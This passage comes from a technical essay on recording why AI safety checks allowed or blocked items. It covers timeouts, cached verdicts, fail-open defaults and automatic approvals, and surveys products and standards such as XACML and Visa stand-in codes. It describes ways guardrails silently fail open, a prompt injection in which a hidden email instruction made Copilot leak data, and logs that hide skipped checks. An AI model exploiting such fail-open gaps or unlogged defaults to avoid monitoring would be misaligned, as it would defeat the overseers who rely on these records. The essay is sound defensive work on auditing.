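The `BotScoreSrc` field in Cloudflare's logs names the detection engine behind each score, and one of its possible values is "Not Computed". Cloudflare's log documentation, *HTTP requests*, listed the field as early as July 2024. The postmortem does not report what the field contained during the outage. If it contained "Not Computed", customers could have ruled out their thresholds as the cause from this field alone. They would still have had to guess why there was no score, because the current documentation uses the label for internal requests and for requests that another feature handled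 first, and does not mention a failed model.

Cloudflare's engineers also looked in the wrong places at first. The query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the result was good or bad depending on which part of the database ran it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. They suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. They deployed a correct file at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The newer engine's errors were visible, so a missing decision source does not explain this delay. Finding the cause could take much longer when there are no visible errors.

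None of the repairs listed in the postmortem involved retraining the bot model. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that its system would now reject an unreadable file and keep the previous one, or fail open if there was none. The plan quoted in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025) also included logging the error and, if necessary, passing traffic "without scoring". But if the system still gives unscored requests a zero, a customer's rule could block them despite the fail-open default.

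### Working out the source afterwards

Without a source field, the investigators of the customer file can try to infer which component made the decision from timing or error logs, or by rerunning the checks on the email.

Timing is the weakest of these clues. A check that took 300 milliseconds probably timed out, and one that took less than a millisecond was probably done by a rule. But a classifier that answered after 299 milliseconds looks almost the same as one that never answered, and the morning log records only whole seconds.

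Error logs are more useful when they include the cause of the error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. One job failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". It failed because a backup model provider's free quota had run out, and the provider's reply included that reason. But one program wrapped the reply in a general error, the next never read the body of that error, and the last kept only the error's code and standard phrase.

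An empty error log can also mislead. The same assistant failed to back up its data for 60 days because the operating system denied it access to an external drive. The system also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis software recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's own log.

Replay would work well for the invented chatbot under ideal conditions. Suppose investigators resubmit all 380 missed violations to the same classifier, which now has time to answer and always gives the same verdict on the same text. It blocks 180 of the 200 that had timed out. It allows the other 20, along with the 180 it had wrongly allowed the first time. A "block" on replay would prove that the original "allow" came from the default, and an "allow" would mean a 90% chance that it came from the classifier.

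Real systems seldom meet these conditions. The model may have changed. Cloudflare, for example, warns that bot scores can shift as its model retrains. Cloudflare also uses a cookie to factor in a visitor's other requests, so the same request sent alone may get a different score. A temporary fault may have passed, and during the November outage five minutes could have been enough for that to happen. A judge model that picks its words partly at random can return different verdicts on identical text. If the safety service cached the original "allow", a replay may return the stored copy.

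*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that investigators need the complete inputs to the model, its exact version, and settings such as the random seed to reconstruct an incident. For severe incidents, it suggests that developers give investigators secure access to the same version in the same runtime environment. That would remove several of these differences, but it would not recreate how busy the classifier was at 09:14:20.

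### Repairing the wrong part

KinyaMed is an experimental system that sorts patients' written symptom descriptions in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. No patient has used it. Bayizere (2026) reports in *KinyaMed* that an earlier version switched to keyword matching whenever no model was configured. In tests, the keyword matcher caught only a small minority of critical cases and sent most critical cases to the routine queue "with a confident message". The paper omits the exact rates and marks them "NOT REPRODUCIBLE" because the script that measured them was never added to the project's repository.

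If a clinic had used that version, its staff might have concluded that the model underestimated urgency and asked for more training data, even though no model had run. Bayizere removed the keyword fallback. When no model is working, the service now returns an error with an instruction for staff to assess the patient themselves, and adds nothing to the queue.

Bayizere also describes a misdiagnosis that recording the decision source would not have prevented. The model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was missing its files. The model still loaded without an error, treated every word as unknown, and returned the same default answer each time with normal-looking probabilities. Bayizere first thought the model had learned to predict only one class, but an earlier table of results contradicted this. Retraining would not have replaced the missing files. A log that named the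 source as "live evaluation" would have been correct, since the model did run. The test program now checks the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary and the share of words it fails to recognise.

A check may also work properly but lack the information it needs. Before releasing some answers, SAFESHIELD, the safety system for small language models, compares them with the documents it has retrieved. Zhou and colleagues withheld those documents from the release check in 200 examples and changed nothing else. The share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of blocked answers rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. A log entry attributing those blocks to the release check would be accurate, but a team that retrained the check for that reason would be repairing the wrong part. SAFESHIELD's logs, called decision traces, include the evidence each stage consulted, so an investigator should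 be able to see that the documents were missing.

Zhou and colleagues also ran SAFESHIELD on 600 difficult scenarios, of which it mishandled 102. They argue that the traces allow an investigator to find the point where each error first becomes visible. However, they do not report how many errors the traces located at each stage. Their breakdown is by the kind of scenario:

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Mishandled |
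|---|---|---|
| Harmful or adversarial requests | 240 | 45 |
| Unsafe output | 120 | 36 |
| Answers that need retrieved documents | 90 | 15 |
| Questions likely to produce false answers | 105 | 3 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 3 |

The paper assigns the 45 harmful or adversarial requests to the input check, but the output check could also have stopped any that got through, so a developer cannot tell from the table alone which of the two to improve. The researchers also did not test whether human auditors can use the traces. The case for the traces therefore rests on their design rather than on any measured benefit to an investigation.

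### Failures that nobody notices

An investigation can start only after somebody has noticed a problem, and a failure logged as a normal result gives nobody a reason to look. Wu collected 22 incidents from the personal assistant between 9 April and 2 June 2026. In each one, the system had failed while all its automatic indicators reported that it was healthy. Wu sorted them into five classes according to how the failure escaped notice:

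| How the failure escaped notice | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The operating system or another program behaved unexpectedly | 1 |
| The code relied on an assumption that was false in the live system | 4 |
| Software discarded the error or removed its cause | 5 |
| A model or a fallback turned the failure into plausible false content | 4 |
| Someone skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 |

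The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone discovered them. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour, but about 70% of the discoveries came from a person noticing something odd in its output.

Some of these failures affected the checks themselves. For months, 67 of the 827 checks ran no code because the program looked for it in the wrong field, and each one counted as a pass. Separately, the summary counted checks with the status "fail" but not those with the status "error", so it reported that every rule held when many checks had crashed.

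In another case, the assistant recorded a false source. A weekly review job could not get an answer from its language model and sent leftover headings instead. Its status file still contained `"llm": true`, because the code wrote that value whether or not the model had answered. A source field helps only if the code that produces the verdict also sets the field.

Someone must also read the log. One component could not find a file it needed and ran in an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody noticed. Bayizere likewise counts thirteen times when the KinyaMed project correctly recorded a fact that nobody then read. The chance that nobody will read it is probably the best objection to expecting much from a new log field. This objection applies less to investigating a problem, when someone is already searching the log, than to discovering it.

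Wu found three kinds of cause in nearly every incident: a trigger that started it, a flaw that spread it, and a gap that concealed it. For the customer file, the trigger was a busy classifier, the flaw was a default that sent unexamined emails, and the gap was a log that recorded the default as an ordinary "allow". Adding servers would address only the trigger. In Wu's records, every problem that recurred did so after a repair that addressed only the trigger.

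The study covers one system with one owner. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the postmortems, and no independent annotator checked the classifications. Only incidents with a completed postmortem qualified, so the study omits failures that were still unnoticed, the longest of which may have lasted more than 60 days. Wu also concedes that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The same mechanisms are likely to occur in other systems, though the percentages may differ.

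### What investigators ask for

Ezell and colleagues divide the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools an agent used. The logs should cover every component, including "outputs from classifiers and other guardrails", with timestamps and an identifier for the model or component.

For the customer file, this would be much better than five lines of "allow". If the classifier's own log held an input but no output, investigators could infer a timeout. But the list doesn't include which route produced a verdict. The function that calls the classifier returned "allow", and logging that output would meet the list's requirements but hide the timeout. The paper's list covers errors and their causes only for the agent's tools, not for its guardrails. A cached verdict or a standing approval would be just as easy to miss. Adding the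 decision source to the list would take one line. Wu proposes adding two other items, how long the incident went unnoticed and who finally noticed it.

Complete activity logs also contain users' private text, so companies limit how long they keep them. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic, which stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Wu's longest failure went undiscovered for twice that long. A source label such as "timeout default" contains no private text, so a company could keep it for years.

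*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal reason why a missing field matters. When an auditor checks a policy against a log, the result can be "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". If none of the relevant entries has a field that the policy depends on, the result is undecidable, however many entries there are. For example, the office might require the classifier to examine every email that contains customer data. The morning log cannot show whether any email met that requirement.

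Nobody can add the source field later if the system never recorded it. Nian and colleagues attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent without logs, by hiding statistical signals in text that several AI agents produced together. A one-word verdict is presumably too short to carry such a signal.

### Few public reports name the layer that failed

Outside investigators usually have even less information. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues tried to analyse this vulnerability, EchoLeak, from public information. They could establish that Copilot's filters had not stopped the attack, but not why. A filter that examined the email and judged it harmless would need a different repair from one that never examined it.

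This lack of detail is common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers 487 public records of AI agents that failed or that researchers showed could fail, with a field for how any safety controls performed. For 390 of the records, about 80%, the public sources contain no information on this. The paper leaves the field out of its statistics because it was judged too incomplete to analyse. The other records do not necessarily name the layer that failed, so the share that does may be below 20%.

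The registry depends on what companies, researchers and journalists choose to publish, so it is not a random sample. Kumar and colleagues note that reports of controls that worked are rare, and disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents. The gap in the sources is real despite these limitations, though companies may well hold better records than they publish.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". One approach it covers uses language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. If a report says only that a guardrail allowed a harmful action, the model can list a missed detection, an old cache entry and a timeout as possible causes, but the report contains no evidence for choosing between them.

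## What do today's products record?

Langfuse makes software that records what AI applications do. Its product includes an AI agent that can call tools for the user. The agent runs a call without asking for approval if the tool's name begins with a certain prefix, if the tool is on an allowlist, or if a policy for the user's role permits the call. Until version 4.18.0, the code that made this choice logged nothing, so a reader of the trace (the step-by-step record of a request) could not tell these calls from calls that a person had approved.

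An outside developer noticed the gap and submitted a change that labels each tool call with its approval source: a person, an authorization for the conversation, or a policy. Langfuse accepted the change within nineteen minutes. The change does not alter what the agent approves, and the developer wrote a test that compares the old and new versions on all eight branches of the approval code. These details come from the developer, who works on agent monitoring and so has a professional interest in such gaps.

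*Langfuse August Update* (Marc, 2025) announced that users could mark a step in a trace as a guardrail, just as they could mark one as an agent or a tool. The label identifies the kind of step but not how the step reached its result, which a reader also needs to know.

The same developer reported a similar gap in Retire.js, a tool that scans software for JavaScript libraries with known security holes. Retire.js downloads its list of known holes, and its `--insecure` option makes it accept the list without verifying the server that sent it. Someone who controlled the network could then remove holes from the list, and the scan would miss them. Two scans, one with verification and one without, produced identical reports.

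The maintainer of Retire.js declined a first complaint about the option to ignore certificate errors, which is intentional and still works as before, but agreed that readers of the report should know about it. According to the project's *Changelog*, version 5.5.0 added the sources of the vulnerability lists to the reports, and version 5.6.0 added an entry for ignored certificate errors.

The maintainer added the new entry to the exported reports but not to the screen output. The person at the screen knows they just typed `--insecure`, but a report may go to somebody who never saw the command. The same reasoning applies to the office assistant. The engineer on duty at 09:14 may well have known that the classifier was overloaded, but an auditor who receives the exported log three months later sees only "allow".

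Retire.js adds the entry only if the user set the option. A report without the entry may therefore come from a verified scan or from an older version of the tool, and the reader has to check the version to tell which. A field that always appeared, with the value true or false, would avoid this.

Other products can be tested the same way, by checking whether someone with only the exported log could tell a live "allow" from a timeout, a cached verdict or an automatic approval. Many makers don't date their documentation, so where version numbers exist, they have to serve as dates.

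### Gateways and guard products

A gateway is software between an application and the language models it uses, where a company can apply the same checks to all its traffic. LangWatch's *Guardrails* describes a gateway that can check a request before the model receives it, the finished reply, and each piece of a reply as it streams to the user. If the check on a finished reply itself fails, the gateway blocks the reply by default. The error code is then `guardrail_upstream_unavailable` rather than `guardrail_blocked`, which distinguishes this case from an ordinary block.

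The record is weaker if the customer chooses fail-open. The first version of the gateway has no fail-open attribute in the trace for requests and finished replies. It logs a warning, and operators must infer the rest from the type of error and the check's own trace. The gateway also keeps a running count of verdicts, with `fail_open` counted separately from `allow`, `block` and `modify`. An auditor could calculate the inconclusive share from this count but would need the warnings to identify the requests.

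For streamed pieces, the gateway always fails open if a check takes longer than 50 milliseconds, letting the piece through unchecked, because LangWatch considers a stalled reply worse than an occasional unchecked piece. The trace does have an attribute for this failure, but the documentation contradicts itself about the count. In one passage, LangWatch tells operators to watch the `fail_open` count for streamed pieces as the only signal that checking has stopped. In another, it says the gateway handles these failures internally and does not count them. If the second passage is correct, an operator watching the count will see zero even when every check is timing out.

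One of the settings is similarly misleading. The switch labeled "Default-block on evaluator failure" makes the gateway fail open when it is on and fail closed when it is off, so an investigator who relied on the label would reconstruct the opposite of what happened.

API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, which covers version 1.11.0 of the company's AISIX gateway, describes a fuller record. For each request, a usage event lists which guardrails applied and whether one of them blocked the request. If the gateway let the request past one or more failed checks, the event records only the first reason. The gateway's timing data label every block as `blocked`, including fail-closed blocks, but a second label, `error_type`, shows whether the check was unavailable or found a violation. An auditor could use `error_type` to split an observed block rate into live and default blocks.

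In AISIX's monitoring mode, the gateway records `would_block` for each item that the check would have stopped. If the check failed, the record also includes a tag such as `custom_timeout`. Without the tag, a slow check would look like an overcautious one, and the customer might loosen a policy when the server was the problem.

These tags come from a limited set, and API7 keeps the screened text and any free-text explanation out of the guardrail fields. LangWatch leaves reasons out of its count because monitoring software keeps a separate total for every distinct label, and free text would keep adding new ones. A short code avoids this problem and doesn't store private text, so it is a practical way to record the source of a decision.

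Cisco's DefenseClaw also has a component that checks traffic to and from language models. According to Cisco AI Defense, it stores each verdict with an action, a severity, a reason, the findings and the scanner that produced them, so a reader should be able to tell whether a verdict came from a fixed rule or the judge model. But the judge has a verdict cache, and the listed fields don't include cache hits, so a reused verdict may look like a new one. In the default mode, "observe", DefenseClaw records block verdicts but lets the traffic continue. As with Skyvern's log, it would be a mistake to count those verdicts as stopped attacks.

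A contributor to LiteLLM (2025), an open-source gateway, proposed a fail-open setting for one vendor's scanner in December 2025, along with a header that marks a reply as `:unscanned`. LiteLLM can also send documents to Google's filter, Model Armor. If a document exceeds Model Armor's 4-megabyte limit, LiteLLM blocks the request by default but lets the document through unscanned if `fail_on_error: false` is set. An oversized document and a document the filter flags both produce status code 400. In a log that kept only the status code, a large, harmless attachment would look like a detected violation.

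Mend's guardrail library for developers may come closest to recording an "inconclusive" verdict. If a check crashes, the request continues by default, and the result sets `enforcement_triggered` to false and `execution_failed` to true. According to Mend's documentation, the event the library exports also includes the error text. A company that logged only `enforcement_triggered` would not be able to tell from its log whether a check had crashed or had run and found no problem.

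A cache can also hold a verdict that came from a failed scan. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* covers a plugin for Prisma AIRS, the scanner in LiteLLM's proposed change. When a scan fails under the default setting, one part of the plugin stores a "synthetic block result" in its cache and adds a warning. A later component that reads the cache will find a block, although no scan finished. That verdict comes from both a failure default and a cache, so a log that allows only one source per verdict would omit the other.

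Where a safety check is recorded can depend on which system ran it. Redpanda, whose gateway supports models from several cloud providers, records guardrail activity in the request's trace. When the gateway runs the check itself, as it does for models outside Amazon's Bedrock service, it also adds the result to its audit log. An auditor who received only the audit log could therefore miss the checks that Bedrock ran.

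### The cloud providers' own filters

Companies that rent models from a cloud provider often rely on the provider's filter. Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI is fail-open. If it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* shows what the application receives. The status code is 200, the same as for any successful request, and the stated reason for the end of the reply can be an ordinary one. The difference is in the filter results. Here is a shortened comparison, with the normal result from Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*:

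```
filter ran      "hate": { "filtered": false, "severity": "safe" }
filter failed   "error": { "code": "content_filter_error" }
```

Microsoft advises developers to check for the error. A program that only searched the results for `"filtered": true` would not find it in either case and would log both replies as clean. The error is part of the reply sent to the application, so an auditor will see it later only if the application stored it.

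Google's Model Armor reports failures in more detail when an application calls it directly. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* lists a field that shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran. Each filter has its own state, which can be `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`, and a message can give the reason. The result includes the filter version and its release date, which would help an investigator who suspects that an update changed the verdicts.

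The overall match field is less precise. It has two values in use, `MATCH_FOUND` and `NO_MATCH_FOUND`, and Google Cloud says the second means the input passed all filters. If Model Armor skips one filter and the others find nothing, the value is presumably still `NO_MATCH_FOUND`, even though the skipped filter never checked the input. A log should therefore keep the execution fields along with the overall match value.

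Customers see less when Google's own platform calls the Model Armor filter for them. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the filter and continues with the request if the filter is unavailable in the region, unreachable or faulty. Google warns that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses. Customers can see the filter's results only if they turn on Cloud Logging, Google's log service.

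Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of testing software, concludes that a normal reply without a block signal does not prove that screening ran. It recommends turning on logging and tracking skipped checks separately from clean results. Even with logging on, a filter that the platform could not reach writes no result, and Google Cloud does not describe any log entry from the platform for such a skip. An auditor might therefore have to look for requests that have no filter result.

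Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails return one of two overall actions, `NONE` or `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, according to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*. Neither value indicates that a check failed to complete. The response also identifies the guardrail and its version. For the policy that tests whether an answer fits its source material, AWS specifies that the response includes the score and the threshold. An investigator could use these to recalculate old decisions under a corrected threshold.

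The response also includes a count of how much of the material the guardrail covered. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* defines separate counts for text characters and images. Zeph's guardrail reads only the beginning of a long text. If it recorded its coverage this way, a reader could see that its "safe" verdict applied to only part of the text.

AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes another Amazon interface, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check and leaves the application to decide whether to block, redact or warn. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of 1,500 requests a minute and notes that a sudden burst may produce an error, `ThrottlingException`, even below the limit. Amazon does not turn that error into a verdict, which helps keep the record accurate. But each customer has to write the code that handles the error, and a line such as "on any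 error, return allow" would recreate the problem with the customer file.

### Who approved the tool call, and which model answered

Logs for coding agents also have to distinguish approvals by people from approvals by rules and models. Claude Code's `config` label covers several sources, so an investigator who finds it beside a harmful command would not know whether to remove a saved rule, change the permission mode or repair a failed prompt. Langfuse's three labels at least distinguish a policy from an authorization for the conversation.

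Version 0.18.0 of Cloudflare's software kit for building agents adds separate "approval lifecycle" steps to some traces, along with steps for model calls and tool calls. A separate step makes it easier to find an approval and see when it happened. The step still needs a field for the approver, because either a person or a policy can complete it.

An approval also doesn't show what the agent did next. Origin examined three places where an observer can watch an agent's tool calls and found that two show what should happen and only one shows what did. An approval shows only what should happen, since the approved command may crash or have unexpected effects. Someone investigating a harmful command needs records of both the approval and what the command did.

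Systems can also respond to a risky request by sending it to a different model instead of blocking it. The user still gets an answer, and if the log recorded only "allow", investigators would assume that the usual model wrote it. API7's *Headers and Error Codes* describes a header, `x-aisix-served-by`, that identifies the model that produced a successful chat reply when the gateway chose among several.

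Another of the gateway's headers, `x-aisix-cache`, shows whether the model's reply came from the cache. It doesn't show whether the safety verdict was cached, because a gateway could run a new check on an old reply or reuse an old verdict for a new reply. Both headers arrive with the reply, and the application has to store them for later use.

### The products compared

The table gives the answers for each product. "Not documented" means the documentation discussed above describes no way to tell. This label includes products that lack the feature.

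| Product | Can a reader tell a live allow from a failed check? | From a cached verdict? | From an automatic approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langfuse's agent, 4.18.0 | not documented | not documented | yes |
| LangWatch gateway, version 1 | yes, mainly from warnings | not documented | not documented |
| API7 AISIX, 1.11.0 | yes | not documented | not documented |
| DefenseClaw | yes, for unusable replies | not documented | not documented |
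| LiteLLM with Prisma AIRS, proposed December 2025 | yes | not documented | not documented |
| Mend | yes | not documented | not documented |
| Azure OpenAI | yes | not documented | not documented |
| Model Armor, called directly | yes | not documented | not documented |
| Model Armor, called by Google's platform | no, from the reply alone | not documented | not documented |
| Amazon Bedrock's score interface | yes, from the error | not documented | not documented |

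Claude Code is missing because its `config` label covers too much for a plain "yes" or "no".

The makers have paid far more attention to failed checks than to reused verdicts. That is understandable, since a failed check is an obvious security risk and many of these products may not cache verdicts. But DefenseClaw does, so the gap affects at least one product.

The evidence behind the "yes" entries is in a different place for each product. LiteLLM's proposed mark is in a header, Azure's error is in the body of the reply, and LangWatch's warning is in the gateway's own log. Even with these products, a company that exports a single file of verdicts could easily omit the evidence. By the Retire.js maintainer's reasoning, the label should be in whichever record the auditor will receive.

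A buyer can test this before relying on the documentation by making a check time out on purpose, sending one harmless request, and comparing the exported entry with one from a normal request. The developer who reported the Langfuse and Retire.js gaps published scripts that similarly compare the old and new versions of both products. For LangWatch's streamed pieces, such a test would also show which of the two contradictory passages is right.

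### Shared formats for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a trace into spans. Each span covers one timed step, such as a model call, and can carry named attributes. OpenInference builds on OpenTelemetry with conventions for AI applications, including a span type called `GUARDRAIL`. If products used a common attribute to record which component made each safety decision, an auditor could compare their logs without first learning each maker's vocabulary.

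Attribute names differ between products. LangWatch's begin with `langwatch.guardrail`, while Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails* uses names such as `guardrail_decision`. Arize sells software for monitoring AI applications, and its guide shows developers how to add guardrail spans to a customer-support chatbot. The span type comes from OpenInference, but the developer adds the check's name, decision and duration by hand. The decision can be `pass`, `block`, `redact` or `escalate`, with no value to show that the check itself failed.

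The guide's sample code shows why that value matters. It sends ambiguous messages to a judge model, which must answer "attack" or "safe". The code blocks the message if the reply begins with "attack" and returns `pass` for any other reply, including a refusal or a garbled sentence. STORM's topic check has the same flaw.

In Arize's sample, the trace would not show the mistake. The judge function returns the model's words along with the decision, but the code that writes the span stores only the decision. Another line keeps the judge's model call out of the trace to reduce clutter. If the judge refused to answer, the span would contain `pass` and a normal duration, just as it would for a message the judge had examined and cleared.

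When a judge call crashes, however, the code stops before it stores a decision, so the span has none. If an application caught the error and went on to the next message, the guide's analysis would count the affected message as "not blocked". If that message was harmless, the chatbot would get credit for letting it through, even though the customer had received no answer.

Developers who copy the sample can fix both problems with a few lines of code. They would add a fifth decision value for failed and unreadable checks, store the judge's words in a separate attribute, and exclude messages with the new value from the analysis until someone has reviewed them.

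## What should a decision record contain?

Adding a value for failed checks would fix Arize's sample, but an auditor needs more than that to explain a decision. A decision record is the stored entry that holds the facts about how the system handled one item. It should include which checks were due to run, which ran, and what each returned, along with the source of each result and the versions of the rules, model and policy behind it. If the system reused a verdict, the record should include the verdict's age, and if the system used a fallback, the reason. It should also include how the system combined the verdicts and what it then did.

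Developers of access control, email, web caching and card payment systems have had to record similar facts for years. Their published formats contain tested solutions and some mistakes to learn from.

### More than two results

XACML, a standard language for access rules, allows four decisions, while the newer Authorization API allows two. According to OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a decision point returns "Permit" or "Deny" when it reaches a conclusion, "NotApplicable" when it has no policy for the request, and "Indeterminate" when it cannot evaluate the request, for example because of a network error. A separate, optional status code can give the reason. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that adapts XACML to other data formats, keeps the same four values.

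The assistant's card-number rule found no match in the invoice, which is different from judging the invoice safe, so "NotApplicable" is the right model for its result. OASIS warns about systems, including many web servers, that treat "NotApplicable" as permission. A web address can be written in several equivalent ways, so a rule that forbids one spelling may not match another, and the server then grants access. A card number with unusual spacing could get past the card-number rule in the same way. Logging "no match" instead of "allow" at least lets an investigator see that the rule recognised nothing.

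An email standard makes a useful distinction between kinds of failure. *Authentication-Results Header Field* (Kucherawy, 2019) specifies a line that a receiving mail server adds to a message to record how it checked the message's origin. One such check, DKIM, verifies a digital signature. Besides "pass" and "fail", its result can be "temperror", for example when the server temporarily cannot fetch the key it needs, or "permerror", for example when a required part of the message is missing. A later attempt may succeed after a "temperror" but probably won't after a "permerror". If the server ran no origin checks, it can write "none".

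With these additions, the assistant's checks would have the following results:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| allow, block, escalate | The check judged the item | The classifier gives the invoice a low score |
| no match | The rule ran but did not apply | The invoice contains no recognisable card number |
| not run | The system skipped the check | The judge model, after a low score |
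| inconclusive, temporary | The check failed, and a retry may work | The classifier times out |
| inconclusive, permanent | The check failed, and a retry probably won't work | The attachment has a format the classifier cannot read |

XACML also provides a way to tell whether a failed rule could have changed the decision. When a decision point combines its rules, it labels each failed rule with the result the rule could have had. A failed rule that can only forbid is labeled "Indeterminate{D}", and one that can only permit is labeled "Indeterminate{P}". The assistant's card-number rule can only block, so if it crashes on an email that the classifier blocks anyway, the outcome is the same. If the classifier allows the email, a card number may leave the company. The final XACML response contains only "Indeterminate", so an auditor would need to get the more precise label from the decision point's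 own log.

### What the check returned and what the system used

For the customer file, the classifier returned nothing and the safety service used "allow". A single result field has room for only one of these facts, so the record needs two fields per check: `returned` for the check's own result and `used` for the verdict the system acted on. A `source` field shows where the used verdict came from, and `reason` shows why a check did not run or did not supply the verdict itself. With these fields, the emails in the morning log no longer look alike:

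| Email | Check | Returned | Used | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | classifier | allow | allow | live evaluation | |
| Newsletter | classifier | not run | allow | cached verdict | similar text found |
| Price list | supplier rule | allow | allow | rule | |
| Payroll figures | manager | not run | allow | standing approval | approval on file |
| Customer file | classifier | inconclusive | allow | failure default | timeout |

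The price list still looks like a normal decision, so its record also needs the version fields.

A decision record should list a verdict's source separately from the reason that source was used, because a cache may supply the verdict when something else has failed. *The Cache-Status HTTP Response Header Field* (Nottingham) defines how web caches can report what they did with a request. If a stored page is too old, a cache normally asks the original server for a new copy, but it may use the old one if the server is down. The cache can then report an ordinary "hit". The header has standard values for why a cache forwarded a request to the server, but none for why it used an expired copy. If a safety service reused an old verdict during a classifier outage, the source would be "cached verdict" and the reason "timeout". Without the reason, an auditor counting classifier failures would miss this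 one.

Card networks have to mark failure defaults on a large scale. When a customer's bank does not respond, Visa approves or declines the payment on the bank's behalf, which it calls stand-in processing. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports 101 million payments a year during such outages. Visa approved 67% of them using fixed rules set by the banks, while the banks approved 93% of the payments they answered themselves. Combining the two groups would make the banks look stricter than they are.

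Visa puts the outcome and its source in separate fields. In Visa's *Request and response codes*, an approved payment has the action code 00, and a response code shows who answered. In the older list of response codes, 5 means that the bank answered, and 1 means that the request to the bank timed out. The action code alone would not show who approved a payment. According to Enfuce, a card payment processor, payments approved by Visa or Mastercard while standing in for the bank also have the code 00. Another Visa field records whether the card's security code matched. Its value is P if nobody checked the code, for instance because Visa was standing in for the bank.

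These source codes have become less informative. The older code 4 covers an unavailable bank, but also invalid card data and any case that no other code fits. The newer list for the same field has only two values, and neither identifies a bank's own response. Fiserv's *Stand-in Details*, a payment processor's guide, defines one of them, V, as a response from either the bank or the stand-in system, so someone who reads only this field can no longer tell which one responded. The guide also lists a second Visa field with more specific reasons, including 9020 for a bank that timed out. Mastercard's equivalent has a code for its stand-in system and may contain the bank's own identifier if the bank answered.

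A short list can keep the important distinctions. Visa reduced its codes for checking a customer's address from 17 to six but kept separate values for an address that does not match and a check that reached no result. Increase, a company that offers card services through software, uses two fields. One shows that the card network acted, and the other can contain `issuer_error`, which means Increase did not process the request in time.

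The source should also identify which fallback answered. In October 2020, Visa introduced a neural network that answers for banks during outages by imitating their past decisions, and it agrees with the banks more than 95% of the time. Neither list of response codes has a value that distinguishes the network's answers from those of the fixed rules. If the network started approving fraudulent payments, an investigator would need that distinction to know whether to correct the network or a bank's rules.

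### Who fills in the source?

A source field can mislead if the component that failed also writes it. Wu's assistant recorded `"llm": true` for a review that no language model had written. The function that returned "allow" for the customer file could just as easily have returned "allow, live evaluation".

The code that calls the check is in a better position to set the source, because it can test whether a usable reply arrived in time. In the safety service, this might look as follows:

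```
reply = call_classifier(email, time_limit = 300 ms)

if reply is in time and has a score and a model version:
    returned = verdict_for(reply.score)
    used     = returned
    source   = "live"
else:
    returned = "inconclusive"
    used     = failure_default
    source   = "failure_default"
    reason   = error_code(reply)
```

The safety service accepts a reply as live only if it contains a score and a model version. The old function's error branch returned only the word "allow", so the safety service would now record that reply as inconclusive. A developer could still write a classifier that returns a made-up score after an error, but this is much harder to do by accident.

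The test does not catch a model that runs but is broken, as KinyaMed's was when its tokenizer files were missing. Detecting that kind of fault requires testing the model itself.

Each part of the record should also name the component that wrote it. Kucherawy requires the Authentication-Results header to identify the service that ran the checks, because mail programs use that name to decide whether to trust the results. A record that is impossible to alter can still have been wrong from the start, and Wang and colleagues treat how a record was produced separately from how well it is protected against later changes.

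### Versions, ages and defaults

An XACML decision point can return a list of the policies that applied to a request, and each entry must give an exact version, not a range such as "31 or earlier". However, OASIS permits the list to include every policy in force, as long as it omits none that contributed to the decision. A list of 200 policies would meet the standard but would hardly help someone find the rule that released the price list. The assistant should list the rules it evaluated, with their versions.

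The meaning of a result can also depend on the version of the check that produced it. In the email header, each check can have a version number, and Kucherawy advises software to ignore results from versions it does not support, since a newer version might use different criteria for a "pass". An "allow" from the assistant's classifier similarly depends on the model and threshold used.

For a reused verdict, the record needs the number and time of the original decision. The Cache-Status header instead gives the seconds left before a stored copy expires. The entry `hit; ttl=-412` means the cache used a copy 412 seconds after it had expired. This shows whether the cache exceeded its time limit, but the limit may have been too long, so an auditor also needs the verdict's age.

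Nottingham has each cache add its own entry and advises it to keep the earlier ones, so a reader can follow a response through several caches. Safety verdicts may also need a separate entry for each cache. If both the safety service and the mail gateway stored verdicts, a single "cached" label would not show which of them held the outdated one.

The record also has to show where the failure default was applied. In XACML, the enforcement point decides how to handle an "Indeterminate" result. A "deny-biased" enforcement point refuses everything except an explicit permission, while a "permit-biased" one allows everything except an explicit refusal. The OASIS standard leaves the behaviour of a basic enforcement point undefined in this case.

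In the assistant, the safety service applies the default when the classifier fails. But if the whole safety service is down, the mail gateway needs its own default, and the two defaults may differ. So the gateway should record any default it applied and whether it sent the email.

### Two complete records

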